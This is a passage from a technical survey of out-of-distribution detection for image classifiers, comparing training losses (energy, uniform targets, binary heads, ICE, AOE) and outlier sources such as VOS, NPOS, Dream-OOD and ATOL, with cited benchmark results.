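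The helicopter's logits of 5, 2 and 1 give an energy of −5.07. If m_in is −8 and m_out is −4, this energy is 1.07 too low, so the penalty is 1.07², or 1.14. Subtracting 1.07 from every logit removes the penalty and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The network can therefore still give the helicopter a 93.6% probability of being a car while its energy marks it as unfamiliar. This is impossible with uniform targets, because the same softmax probabilities must both classify the input and show whether it is unfamiliar.

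Because cross-entropy leaves the overall height of the logits free, a network can in principle minimise it and the energy penalties at once.

### A background class or a binary head

A more direct approach is to label every outlier as class K + 1, the background class, and train an ordinary classifier with K + 1 outputs. Inputs such as the helicopter then have their own class. Two natural scores are 1 minus the probability of the background class and the highest probability among the K known classes. These scores can rank inputs differently.

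Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, obtain K + 1 probabilities without any outliers. They train K yes-or-no classifiers, one per known class, each with the other known classes as its negative examples. They then combine the K logits into

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

and assign whatever probability remains to the unknown class. For logits of 5, 2 and 1 the remainder is 0.6%, and for 1, −2 and −3 it is 25.6%, although the ordinary softmax output is the same in both cases. The remainder equals 1/(1 + exp(−E(x))), so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy does. Training the classes separately can reduce accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues add ordinary cross-entropy to the loss to prevent this.

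The last main version keeps the K-class softmax intact and adds a separate output for detection. This binary head estimates p(i | x), the probability that x is ID. (The letter i stands for "in-distribution".) The full loss is

E_ID[−log p(y | x)] + E_ID[−log p(i | x)] + λ · E_OOD[−log(1 − p(i | x))]

The class outputs and the binary output have separate final weights, so they affect each other only through the layers they share. Tao and colleagues use a small network on top of the shared features as their binary head, but only during training. At test time they score inputs by the maximum softmax probability, so the head helps only if training it improved the shared features.

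A binary head can also learn from ID images that have no class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by keeping the labels of only one CIFAR-10 image in ten. Outlier Exposure, which could use only the labelled images, had an accuracy of 72.5% and an average FPR95 of 86.4%. The network with a binary head had an accuracy of 86.7% and an average FPR95 of 28.4%.

### What each loss would learn with unlimited data

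Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out the ideal solution of each loss, the output that minimises the expected loss at every input separately. This solution shows what output the loss trains a network towards, though a real network only approximates it.

The central quantity is again p(i | x). If ID inputs have density p(x | i) and training outliers have density p(x | o), then

p(i | x) = p(x | i) / (p(x | i) + λ · p(x | o))

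where λ is the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. A well-trained binary head outputs this probability directly.

For the energy loss, suppose a fraction p of the inputs at x are ID and that the energy lies between the margins. The expected penalty is proportional to p(E − m_in)² + (1 − p)(m_out − E)², which is lowest at

E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out

The ideal energy therefore changes linearly from m_out to m_in as p(i | x) rises from 0 to 1. The negative energy ranks inputs in the same order as a binary head, so the two methods would have the same AUROC and FPR95.

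Uniform targets have a different solution. At x, a fraction p(i | x) of the inputs are ID, with class probabilities p(k | x, i), and the rest have a target of 1/K for every class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target:

p(k | x) = p(i | x) · p(k | x, i) + (1 − p(i | x)) / K

The maximum softmax probability thus depends on how likely x is to be ID and also on how clearly it belongs to one class. Writing M(x) for the highest class probability given that x is ID, Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish three scores:

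| Score | Formula | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | p(i \| x) | Binary head; energy; background class, scored by 1 minus its probability |
| s2 | p(i \| x) · M(x) | Background class, scored by the highest known class |
| s3 | p(i \| x) · (M(x) − 1/K) + 1/K | Uniform targets |

They can disagree even when every estimate is perfect. With K = 10, let input A be very probably ID but hard to classify, and let input B be as likely to be an outlier as not but resemble one class strongly:

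| Input | p(i \| x) | M(x) | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.385 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.425 |

A is far more familiar than B under s1, barely more familiar under s2, and less familiar under s3. Subtracting 1/K from M(x) removes a quarter of A's class confidence but less than a seventh of B's, so s3 gives class confidence more influence than s2 does.

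The value of λ also affects the ranking by s3. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 lowers p(i | x) to 0.905 for A and 0.333 for B. This makes s3 0.371 for A and 0.317 for B, so their order reverses. The ranking by s1 stays the same for every λ, because p(i | x) always increases with the ratio of the two densities. In the experiments with uniform targets, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 52.4% at λ = 0.1 to 35.0% at λ = 1 and 33.3% at λ = 2. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 14.3% and 16.2% over the same range.

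Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which s3 fails completely. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. Each coin has a national side and a common side, which is the same for all countries. The training outliers are poker chips. The best prediction for a photograph of the common side is 1/K for every country, which is also the training target for a poker chip. The maximum softmax probability therefore can't separate the two, while a binary head could do so easily. The score s2 also works, because it is close to 1/K for the common side and close to zero for the chip.

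The score s1 relies on p(i | x), which compares the ID data with the training outliers, and the outliers at test time may be very different. In the extreme case where the training outliers are uniform noise, their density is constant, so p(i | x) ranks inputs by how common they are in the ID data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise. It detected new noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 46% on seven other collections, slightly worse than guessing. s2 and s3 use class confidence, which does not depend on the choice of outliers in the same way, so they can still be informative when p(i | x) is not. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 when the application is unknown.

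### Shared and separate training

The class outputs and the binary head could come from two separate networks. To find out what sharing contributes, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both arrangements with OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million photographs, as the outliers. They tested on seven other collections for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. The average FPR95s, in per cent, were:

| Score | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, shared | CIFAR-100, separate | CIFAR-100, shared |
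|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary head alone (s1) | 23.5 | 19.6 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.0 | 29.3 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| Both combined (s3) | 21.4 | 16.1 | 41.9 | 33.1 |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising. The shared classifier's class outputs were trained with no loss on outliers, yet on CIFAR-10 their FPR95 was little more than half that of an ordinary classifier, because training the binary head changed the features they both use. The effect varies between runs. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 averaged 56.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so the 67.2% in the table came from an unusually poor run.

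Most of the improvement in the combined score from shared training came from the binary head. When Bitterwolf and colleagues paired the shared network's binary head with the separately trained classifier, the FPR95 was 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as with the shared classifier.

The paper also concludes that sharing makes the classifier more accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. The shared network averaged 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.1% on CIFAR-100 over five runs, while the ordinary classifier scored 95.2% and 77.2% in a single run. The paper also says that every outlier-trained method improves accuracy, but in its own results the energy method scored 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% on CIFAR-100, below the ordinary classifier on both.

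The main versions detected OOD inputs about equally well when they used the same kind of score. On CIFAR-10, the five-run averages were 15.5% for uniform targets, 16.0% for a background class with s2 and 16.3% for a binary head with s2. With s1, the background class and the binary head did worse, at 19.2% and 20.5%. On CIFAR-100, the background class instead did better with s1 (31.1%) than with s2 (35.5%). One likely reason is that a classifier with 100 classes is unsure about many ID images, so its class confidence is a poorer sign of whether an image is ID.

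These averages are low mainly because of noise, house numbers and other far OOD images, and the results on near OOD data were weaker. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on CIFAR-100 images, the binary head alone had an average FPR95 of 77.2%, worse than the 60.4% of an ordinary classifier. When the CIFAR-100 network was tested on CIFAR-10 images, every version did worse than the ordinary classifier's 80.6%, and the binary head reached 95.1%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of outliers. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR's creators took their pictures, the binary head's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 24.7%.

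### How the two terms conflict

Shared features can also lower classification accuracy. In *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that training from scratch with outliers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 94.9% with uniform targets and to 94.1% with the energy loss.

They call the first "contradictory gradient". In the helicopter example, the uniform target lowered the logit for car but raised the logits for bus and truck, because their probabilities were below 1/3. Ordinary classification raises a logit only when the image belongs to that class, and a helicopter is neither a bus nor a truck.

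The energy loss avoids this problem by lowering every logit for an outlier, but it causes another on ID images. Wu and colleagues analyse a version without margins, in which the loss on an ID image is −log p(y | x) + λE(x). The first term equals −z_y − E(x), where z_y is the logit of the correct class. At λ = 1 the energies cancel and only −z_y remains, so training raises the correct logit but no longer lowers the wrong ones. The margins in the original method reduce this problem, since the energy penalty is zero once an ID image's energy is below m_in.

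The second explanation is that a logit is a linear function of the features, so it keeps growing as an input moves further from the class boundary. An outlier far out on the "car" side can therefore have a higher car logit than a typical car. Wu and colleagues argue that distance to the centre of the class would better measure whether an input belongs to it.

Third, training moves the features. A uniform target draws outliers towards the region between the classes. In a two-dimensional simulation, outliers that started on the far side of a class passed through it on their way there. While they overlapped, the final layer had to give confident predictions for ID points and uniform ones for outliers in nearly the same place. The simulation let every point move freely, but in a real network features move only when the shared weights change. The simulation therefore illustrates the problem but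 doesn't measure how often it occurs.

### Measuring distance to the class centres

Wu and colleagues' remedy, in-distribution compatible outlier exposure (ICE), replaces the final linear layer with a measure of distance. For a feature vector v, the logit of class k is

hₖ(v) = −(v − mₖ)ᵀ (LLᵀ)⁻¹ (v − mₖ)

where the class centre mₖ and the matrix L are learned. This is minus the squared distance from v to the centre, with the matrix adjusting for the spread and correlation of the features. Its exponential is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further away, so it can serve as a confidence score.

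The closed risk is ordinary cross-entropy on these logits. The detection term has one loss for ID inputs and one for outliers:

- For an ID input of class y, the loss is −h_y(v), which draws the input towards its own centre.
- For an outlier, the loss is −log(1 − exp(maxₖ hₖ(v))), which pushes it away from the nearest centre.

The outlier loss is 0.93 at a squared distance of 0.5 from the nearest centre but only 0.02 at a squared distance of 4, so outliers that are already far away have little effect on the shared features.

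With a CIFAR-10 classifier, again trained from scratch, ICE reached an accuracy of 96.4% and an average FPR95 of 3.3% over five far OOD collections, compared with an FPR95 of 4.0% for uniform targets and 4.1% for the energy loss. When the OOD inputs were CIFAR-100 images, ICE had an FPR95 of 22.4% and uniform targets 27.1%. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, ICE had a higher accuracy than uniform targets (77.7% against 75.8%) but also a higher FPR95 (35.0% against 31.8%).

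It is less clear that the three explanations account for the gains. Replacing the energy loss with ordinary binary cross-entropy while keeping the linear layer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.1% to 95.8%, about three-quarters of the total improvement. Adding the distance layer to the energy loss left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.0%. Without the loss that draws ID inputs to their centres, accuracy fell to 90.4% and the FPR95 rose to 35.6%.

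### Softer targets for outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, keep the linear layer and change the outlier labels. They object to uniform targets because outliers often resemble some classes more than others. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but a uniform target assigns both classes the same probability.

Uniform targets provably shrink the differences between an outlier's logits. The training step lowered the logit for car and raised the one for bus, narrowing the gap between them. More generally, the slopes for two classes differ by the difference in their probabilities, so a small step always brings their logits closer together.

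The loss is meant to cause some shrinking, but Wan and colleagues argue that too much makes outliers harder to detect. They support this with an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of ID inputs and outliers. This is weak evidence, because an upper bound can fall while the gap grows. Apart from a remainder term, the bound is in fact largest when all of an outlier's logits are equal, which is what uniform targets would produce if training fully succeeded. A better argument for softer labels may be that, to give a school bus equal logits, a network has to suppress the features school buses share with trucks, which it needs to recognise trucks.

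Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) uses the network's own prediction as the target, after dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1. For the helicopter's logits of 5, 2 and 1 and T = 4, the target is 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. Training on this target makes the prediction less confident but preserves the order of the classes. At T = 1 the target would equal the prediction, so training on it would change nothing. As T grows, the target approaches the uniform target.

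AOE learns T during training, within a range of 1 to 10. One part of the detection loss measures how far the softened target is from uniform, which pushes T up, and the other measures how far the prediction is from the target, which pushes T down. Wan and colleagues update T and the network's weights either together or alternately. They do not use T at test time.

With joint updates, the average FPR95s and ID accuracies, in per cent, were:

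| ID dataset | Near OOD, uniform | Near OOD, AOE | Far OOD, uniform | Far OOD, AOE | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet classes, and its outliers came from the other 800. AOE did better in every column, but most of the differences are small. On both CIFAR datasets, its accuracy was still slightly below the 95.1% and 77.3% of a classifier trained without outliers.

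Preserving the resemblance between outliers and classes may account for only part of the largest gain, which was on far OOD data for CIFAR-100. When Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels instead, the FPR95 was 50.2%, roughly halfway between the results for uniform targets and AOE. The standard deviations in this comparison were between two and five percentage points, too large to determine how much of the gain is due to the resemblance.

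## Where the training outliers come from

Every loss in the joint objective needs training outliers, but there is no distribution of "everything else" to draw them from, so developers use substitutes: noise, large public datasets, images from generative models, or artificial points inserted just before the network's final layer. A good outlier lies outside the training classes but is hard to separate from them, since a network learns little from easy ones. These requirements conflict because the examples most like the training classes are also the most likely to belong to one.

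### Real datasets and noise

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took their outliers from existing datasets. For classifiers of CIFAR images they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. For larger images they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. A short period of fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. (Their FPR95 treats OOD inputs as positive.)

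The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% when the outliers came from 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference. The outliers also didn't have to resemble the test data. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers improved its detection of icons such as emojis, lowering the FPR95 from 11.4% to 0.3%.

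Noise was much less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD inputs no better than before. Similarly, their text detectors were weaker unless they first made the Wikipedia sentences more like the ID text, because the network could otherwise separate the two by superficial cues. Giving more weight to difficult outliers helped with the hardest test inputs but slightly worsened the detection of noise.

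Large datasets also need cleaning. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images, but this left other photographs of cats and trucks, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should accept. In specialised fields, a large and varied set of suitable outliers may not exist.

### Generating images near the boundary

Lee and colleagues argued that outliers close to the ID data teach a classifier more. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square with sides of 100, the classifier remained overconfident in places around the classes. When they confined the 100 outliers to a square with sides of 40, the classifier was confident only where it had labelled data, even though the rest of the large square contained no outliers. The smaller square has 16% of the area, so its outliers were about six times as dense. More outliers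 would presumably have fixed the first classifier too, but the space of images is far too large to fill with them.

To produce such outliers for images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Lee and colleagues added a term to the usual objective:

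min over G, max over D: β · E_G[KL(U ‖ p(· | x))] + E_ID[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

The last two terms are the ordinary GAN objective and draw the generated images towards the ID data. The first term favours images on which the classifier's output is close to uniform. Together, the three terms should produce images at the edge of the ID data. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, and then the classifier, which learns to give uniform outputs on the generated images.

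Training the CIFAR-10 classifier with a GAN reduced its FPR95 on LSUN scenes from 86.0% to 60.9%, whereas training on house numbers had not helped. However, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD collection to choose settings such as β. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and one model for all the tests, training with the GAN raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on real outliers reduced the FPR95 to 11.8%.

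Lee and colleagues had shown generated points surrounding the in-distribution data in a plane, but they had started from a classifier already trained on outliers close to the data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) reports that when the classifier and the GAN learned together, the generated points were near the data but covered only part of its boundary, even after much tuning. The paper attributes this to the objective, which favours points where the classifier is unsure but does not make them spread all the way round. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same problem and instead perturbs every training example in directions that lead away from the surface on which the data lie.

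### Detection as level-set estimation

Instead of asking what unfamiliar images look like, a detector can try to learn where ID data are rare. Tao and colleagues define its target as the lower level set

L = {x : p(x) ≤ β}

Here p is the density of the ID data, and β is a cut-off (unrelated to the GAN's β) chosen so that an ID input falls in L with 5% probability. If the ID data follow a standard normal distribution, β is 0.058 and L contains every number below −1.96 or above 1.96. A detector that flags exactly the inputs in L is wrong on 5% of ID inputs, the same share as with the usual threshold.

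Fitting a density model to the images and applying a cut-off can fail badly as a way to detect outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one such model, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10 and found that it tended to give images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images. Its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing.

Tao and colleagues work with the features just before the final layer instead of modelling images directly. They train a binary classifier to separate the region where ID features are common from the region L where they are rare. In the ideal version, the ID examples follow p restricted to the first region and the outliers follow p restricted to L. The two groups do not overlap, so the best classifier's decision boundary is exactly where p(x) = β.

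The ideal outliers are the rarest 5% of the in-distribution (ID) data, so none come from new classes. A detector trained on them recognises an image from a new class, such as a helicopter, only if its features fall in the low-density region L and the learned boundary remains accurate far from the training outliers. The result also depends on the choice of features, because stretching one part of the feature space lowers the density there without changing any image.

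### VOS: a Gaussian for each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, had already put a version of this idea into practice as virtual outlier synthesis. They developed it for object detectors, where each object in an image has its own feature vector. One training step goes as follows:

1. Add the new feature vectors to a queue that holds the latest 1,000 for each class.
2. Compute the mean of each class, μₖ, and one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. This gives a Gaussian distribution N(μₖ, Σ) for each class.
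3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
4. Pass the virtual outliers through the final layer to get their logits, and compute the energy of both the outliers and the real objects.
5. Train a small network to tell the two groups apart by their energy, and add its loss to the ordinary training loss.

How far out the virtual outliers lie depends on the number of features. In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 vectors is about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, while half of them are within 1.2. In 512 dimensions, a typical vector is 22.6 standard deviations from the mean and the least likely is at about 25.4, only 12% further. So if the features follow the Gaussians, the virtual outliers are close to the ID data.

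For the road-scene detector, VOS reduced the FPR95 on MS-COCO objects from 60% with the energy score to 44%, with no loss of accuracy on the ten known classes. Du and colleagues also compared several sources of outliers on a detector for 20 everyday kinds of object, with MS-COCO again as the OOD data:

| Training outliers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7 |
| Blends of two training objects | 61.2–64.0 |
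| Background regions of the training images | 63.5–77.3 |
| Training features with added noise | 66.7–68.0 |
| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Pure Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real photographs from OpenImages | 90.2 |

Training with blends, background regions or noisy features as outliers gave worse results than training with no outliers. Du and colleagues attribute the result for background regions to their closeness to the ID data. Surprisingly, pure noise gave almost half the improvement that VOS did. Real photographs gave the best results, but OpenImages and MS-COCO are both general photo collections, so the training outliers probably resembled the test data.

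### NPOS: outliers from nearest neighbours

VOS assumes that the features of every class form an elliptical cloud of the same shape. Tao and colleagues drop this assumption in non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), which estimates density from the distances between feature vectors:

1. Scale every feature vector to length 1 and find its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training data. A large distance means that ID data are sparse there.
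2. Select the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points.
3. Around each boundary point, draw several candidates by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ².
4. Keep the candidate whose own k-th nearest neighbour is farthest away.
5. Train a small network to separate the ID features from these outliers with a binary cross-entropy loss, and add this open risk to the closed risk.

For example, suppose five training features lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 (ignoring the scaling) and k is 2. Their distances to the second-nearest neighbour are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the boundary point is 6. If adding noise gives candidates at 5.2, 6.5 and 7.4, their distances to the second-nearest training feature are 2.2, 3.5 and 4.4, and NPOS keeps 7.4.

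For its closed risk, NPOS also replaces ordinary cross-entropy on a linear layer with a loss that draws each image's features towards a fixed direction for its class. This makes the classes more compact and the boundary points easier to find.

Tao and colleagues tested NPOS by fine-tuning CLIP B/16, a model pre-trained to match images with their captions. The OOD images showed plants, animals, scenes and textures from classes outside the training set. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-1k has all 1,000. The results, in per cent, were:

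| Method | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-1k FPR95 | ImageNet-1k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.87 | 94.64 | 67.31 | 79.64 |
| Energy | 19.27 | 94.64 | 47.67 | 79.64 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 17.91 | 94.64 | 42.19 | 79.64 |
| VOS | 19.16 | 94.14 | 43.24 | 79.64 |
| VOS with NPOS's closed risk | 15.08 | 94.38 | 41.32 | 79.58 |
| NPOS | 5.76 | 94.76 | 37.93 | 79.42 |

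On ImageNet-100, NPOS lowers the FPR95 from the 17.91% achieved by the best post-hoc score to 5.76%, a large improvement. This is a fairer measure of what NPOS adds than the fall from 41.87% that Tao and colleagues emphasise, because the first three methods all use the same ordinary classifier, and changing only the score takes the FPR95 from 41.87% to 17.91%. VOS did slightly worse than the best post-hoc score.

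The closed risk accounts for much of that improvement. With ordinary cross-entropy in its place, NPOS had an FPR95 of 17.94%, no better than the nearest-neighbour score without outliers. NPOS's outliers also helped, since VOS with the same closed risk still had an FPR95 of 15.08%.

On ImageNet-1k, NPOS beat the nearest-neighbour score by only about four points. It did much better on textures and on plants and animals, but worse on both scene datasets, where its FPR95s were 43.8% and 45.3%, compared with 35.6% and 39.6% for the nearest-neighbour score.

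The advantage on ImageNet-100 also depends on the network. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a ResNet-34, a much smaller network than CLIP. NPOS did worse than the nearest-neighbour score, with an FPR95 of 44.0% against 41.4% and an accuracy of 85.4% against 87.6%. On CIFAR-100, NPOS was still far ahead, with an FPR95 of 46.7% against 74.3%.

### Images from diffusion models

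A virtual outlier is a list of numbers, so a developer can't look at it to check whether it makes sense. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du and colleagues turn such outliers into pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Their method, Dream-OOD, has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each training image line up with the vector that Stable Diffusion uses for the name of its class.
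2. Find boundary points among these features and add noise to them, as in NPOS.
3. Put each resulting vector in the place of the class name and let the diffusion model generate an image from it.
4. Train a classifier on the real images together with 1,000 generated outliers per class.

With the ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 38.8%, the lowest in the comparison, and an accuracy of 87.5%. The best post-hoc method, ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, had an FPR95 of 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD's FPR95 was 40.3%.

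Du and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-100. Using those images as outliers gave an AUROC of 87.8%, lower than the 92.0% for Dream-OOD and the 90.0% for the maximum softmax probability without any outliers. Real images of many classes had worked well for Hendrycks and colleagues, so variety alone isn't enough to make outliers useful.

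*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from real training images instead. A language model that can read images lists the surroundings of the main object, such as the bamboo and the railing around a panda. A diffusion model redraws the picture with those words as its prompt. An ordinary classifier then computes the new picture's energy, which guides small changes to the diffusion model's starting noise. After three rounds, the surroundings have usually replaced the panda, but the setting and style remain.

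They used these images to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector that compares each image with the class names and thousands of other words. On ImageNet-1k, the average FPR95 fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. When they used only images generated from the other words, it fell only to 21.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two of the four OOD collections.

Although the method aims at the boundary, it helped less with near OOD inputs than with far ones. On the OpenOOD benchmark, the FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 17.1% for far OOD inputs but only from 74.7% to 71.7% for near OOD inputs. Li and colleagues point out that methods with higher near-OOD scores trained on all of ImageNet, while theirs used 50,000 of its images.

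*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) builds on VOS and argues that standard benchmarks overlook fine distinctions, such as those between known and unseen animal breeds. *Learning to Explore* (2026) uses a learned policy instead of a fixed sampling rule to generate outliers for graphs (networks of nodes and links). An extra loss term penalises uninformative outliers near or inside the ID region.

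### Outliers that are too easy

Distant outliers contribute little to training because their gradients are small. In a binary cross-entropy loss, the size of an outlier's gradient with respect to the detector's logit equals the probability the detector assigns to "ID". An outlier with a probability of 0.4 therefore has a gradient 400 times as large as one with a probability of 0.001. Once the network has learned an easy cue, such as a noise pattern, the outliers that share it have almost no further effect on the weights.

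The amount of added noise needs tuning. Du and colleagues found that a variance of 0.2 in Dream-OOD produced images too far from the in-distribution (ID) data to help, while smaller values worked better. Tao and colleagues also saw detection worsen when the variance in NPOS was very large, but they attribute this to overlap between the outliers and the ID data.

### Outliers that belong to a training class

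A generator that learns from ID data can easily produce more ID data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues call this "mistaken OOD generation" in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*. They show generated outliers that are recognisable as horses, although "horse" is one of the training classes, and report that the FPR95 rose as the share of such images increased.

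ID images mislabelled as outliers can harm a detector when they come mostly from certain classes, as the ideal solution of a binary head shows. Suppose that 20% of the outliers are really ID images, spread over the classes in the same proportions as the training data. With equal numbers of outliers and ID inputs, p(i | x) can then never exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The ranking of inputs stays the same, so an ideal detector would perform just as well. But if all the mislabelled images are horses, horses get lower scores than other ID images, and the detector may flag them as OOD.

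Zheng and colleagues do not try to remove the mistaken outliers. Their method, auxiliary task-based OOD learning (ATOL), uses generated images to build a second detection task with its own ID and OOD data:

1. In the space of random inputs to the generator, place one Gaussian cluster for each class. Inputs from the dense parts of the clusters produce "auxiliary ID" images, which take the label of their cluster. Inputs from everywhere else produce "auxiliary OOD" images.
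2. Train the generator so that inputs far apart produce images far apart. This is meant to keep the two groups of images separate.
3. Train the classifier on the real classes and on the auxiliary task together.
4. Add a loss that draws the features of each auxiliary class towards those of the real class with the same label.

If the classifier separates the auxiliary OOD images from the auxiliary ID images, and the auxiliary ID images have the same features as real ID images, then the auxiliary OOD images, whatever they look like, must also have different features from real ID images. The classifier can't succeed by flagging everything that looks generated, because both auxiliary groups come from the generator. The argument assumes that the loss on the auxiliary task is close to zero and that the two sets of ID features match, which real training only approximates.

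On CIFAR-10, ATOL had an average FPR95 of 14.7%, compared with 55.6% for Lee and colleagues' GAN and 26.7% for the best of the other GAN-based methods. On ImageNet, it had 51.8%, compared with 72.5% for the best of the others. In separate runs on CIFAR-10, ATOL's FPR95 rose from 14.5% to 22.3% without feature alignment, to 41.1% without the distance constraint, and to 87.6% when the two groups of generator inputs could overlap.

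The realism of the training outliers mattered less than one might expect. Images from an untrained generator with random weights still gave an FPR95 of 20.8% on CIFAR-10. Better generators helped, with BigGAN lowering it to 8.6%.

### Every source is a guess

With all these methods, the developer still has to guess what unknown inputs will be like. A developer who uses web photographs as outliers assumes that unknown inputs will resemble them, and one who uses VOS or NPOS assumes that unknown inputs will have features that are rare among ID data. Even methods that need no outlier dataset may use one indirectly through a pre-trained model. Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion captioned images, and CLIP was also trained on a large collection, so their training data may include many of the things in the OOD test sets.

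The guess about what OOD inputs will look like often affects the choice of hyperparameters too. Lee and colleagues tuned theirs on samples from the same OOD datasets they used for testing. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs using validation datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues did too, and kept the validation outliers separate from the test outliers.

The objection is right, but an inaccurate guess can still be useful. Natural photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis, and ATOL worked with images that didn't look like anything. These outliers resembled the test data only in that they differed from the training classes in many ways. Narrow guesses are riskier, as shown by the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers.

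The outliers that VOS and NPOS generate in feature space cannot represent OOD images whose features coincide with those of ID images, because both methods deliberately place outliers where ID features are rare. Pearce and colleagues attributed much of the error in ordinary detectors to such images. A virtual outlier also enters the network after the feature layers, so it directly trains only the layers that follow. An outlier image passes through the whole network, so its loss can change the features themselves. This may be one reason real photographs did better than VOS.

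A wrong guess can leave a detector worse than one trained without outliers, as the blends of training objects did. Developers can check for this by comparing the detector with a good post-hoc score on OOD data unlike the training outliers. They can also reduce the guesswork by collecting the inputs that a deployed classifier receives, although these are unlabelled and mix ID and OOD data.

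## Learning from unlabelled deployment data

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, call the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives wild data, and describe their distribution as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

The Huber contamination model treats unlabelled deployment data as a mixture, P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out. P_in is the distribution of in-distribution (ID) inputs, P_out is the distribution of the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the system receives, and π is the OOD share, which the developer does not know. The model assumes that the ID part of the mixture follows the training distribution exactly. Photographs of known classes in fog do not follow that distribution, and a later method, SCONE, adds a third component for them.

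### What the mixture reveals

If a share π of the wild data is OOD, a detector that accepts a share a of ID inputs and a share b of OOD inputs accepts a share (1 − π)a + πb of the wild data. If two detectors both accept 95% of ID inputs, the one that accepts fewer wild inputs must also accept fewer OOD inputs. A developer can therefore compare them without knowing which wild inputs are OOD.

The comparison becomes less precise as π falls. With π = 0.1, reducing b from 60% to 20% lowers the share of accepted wild inputs only from 91.5% to 87.5%. Any error in measuring that share is multiplied by 1/π in the estimate of b. In a sample of 10,000 wild inputs, a share near 95% has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, which gives b a standard error of about 2.2 points if π is 0.1 and 22 points if π is 0.01.

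### WOODS: limits instead of a weight

Katz-Samuels and colleagues turn this comparison into a training method called WOODS. It minimises the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts, subject to two limits:

- The detector flags at most a share α of the labelled ID inputs.
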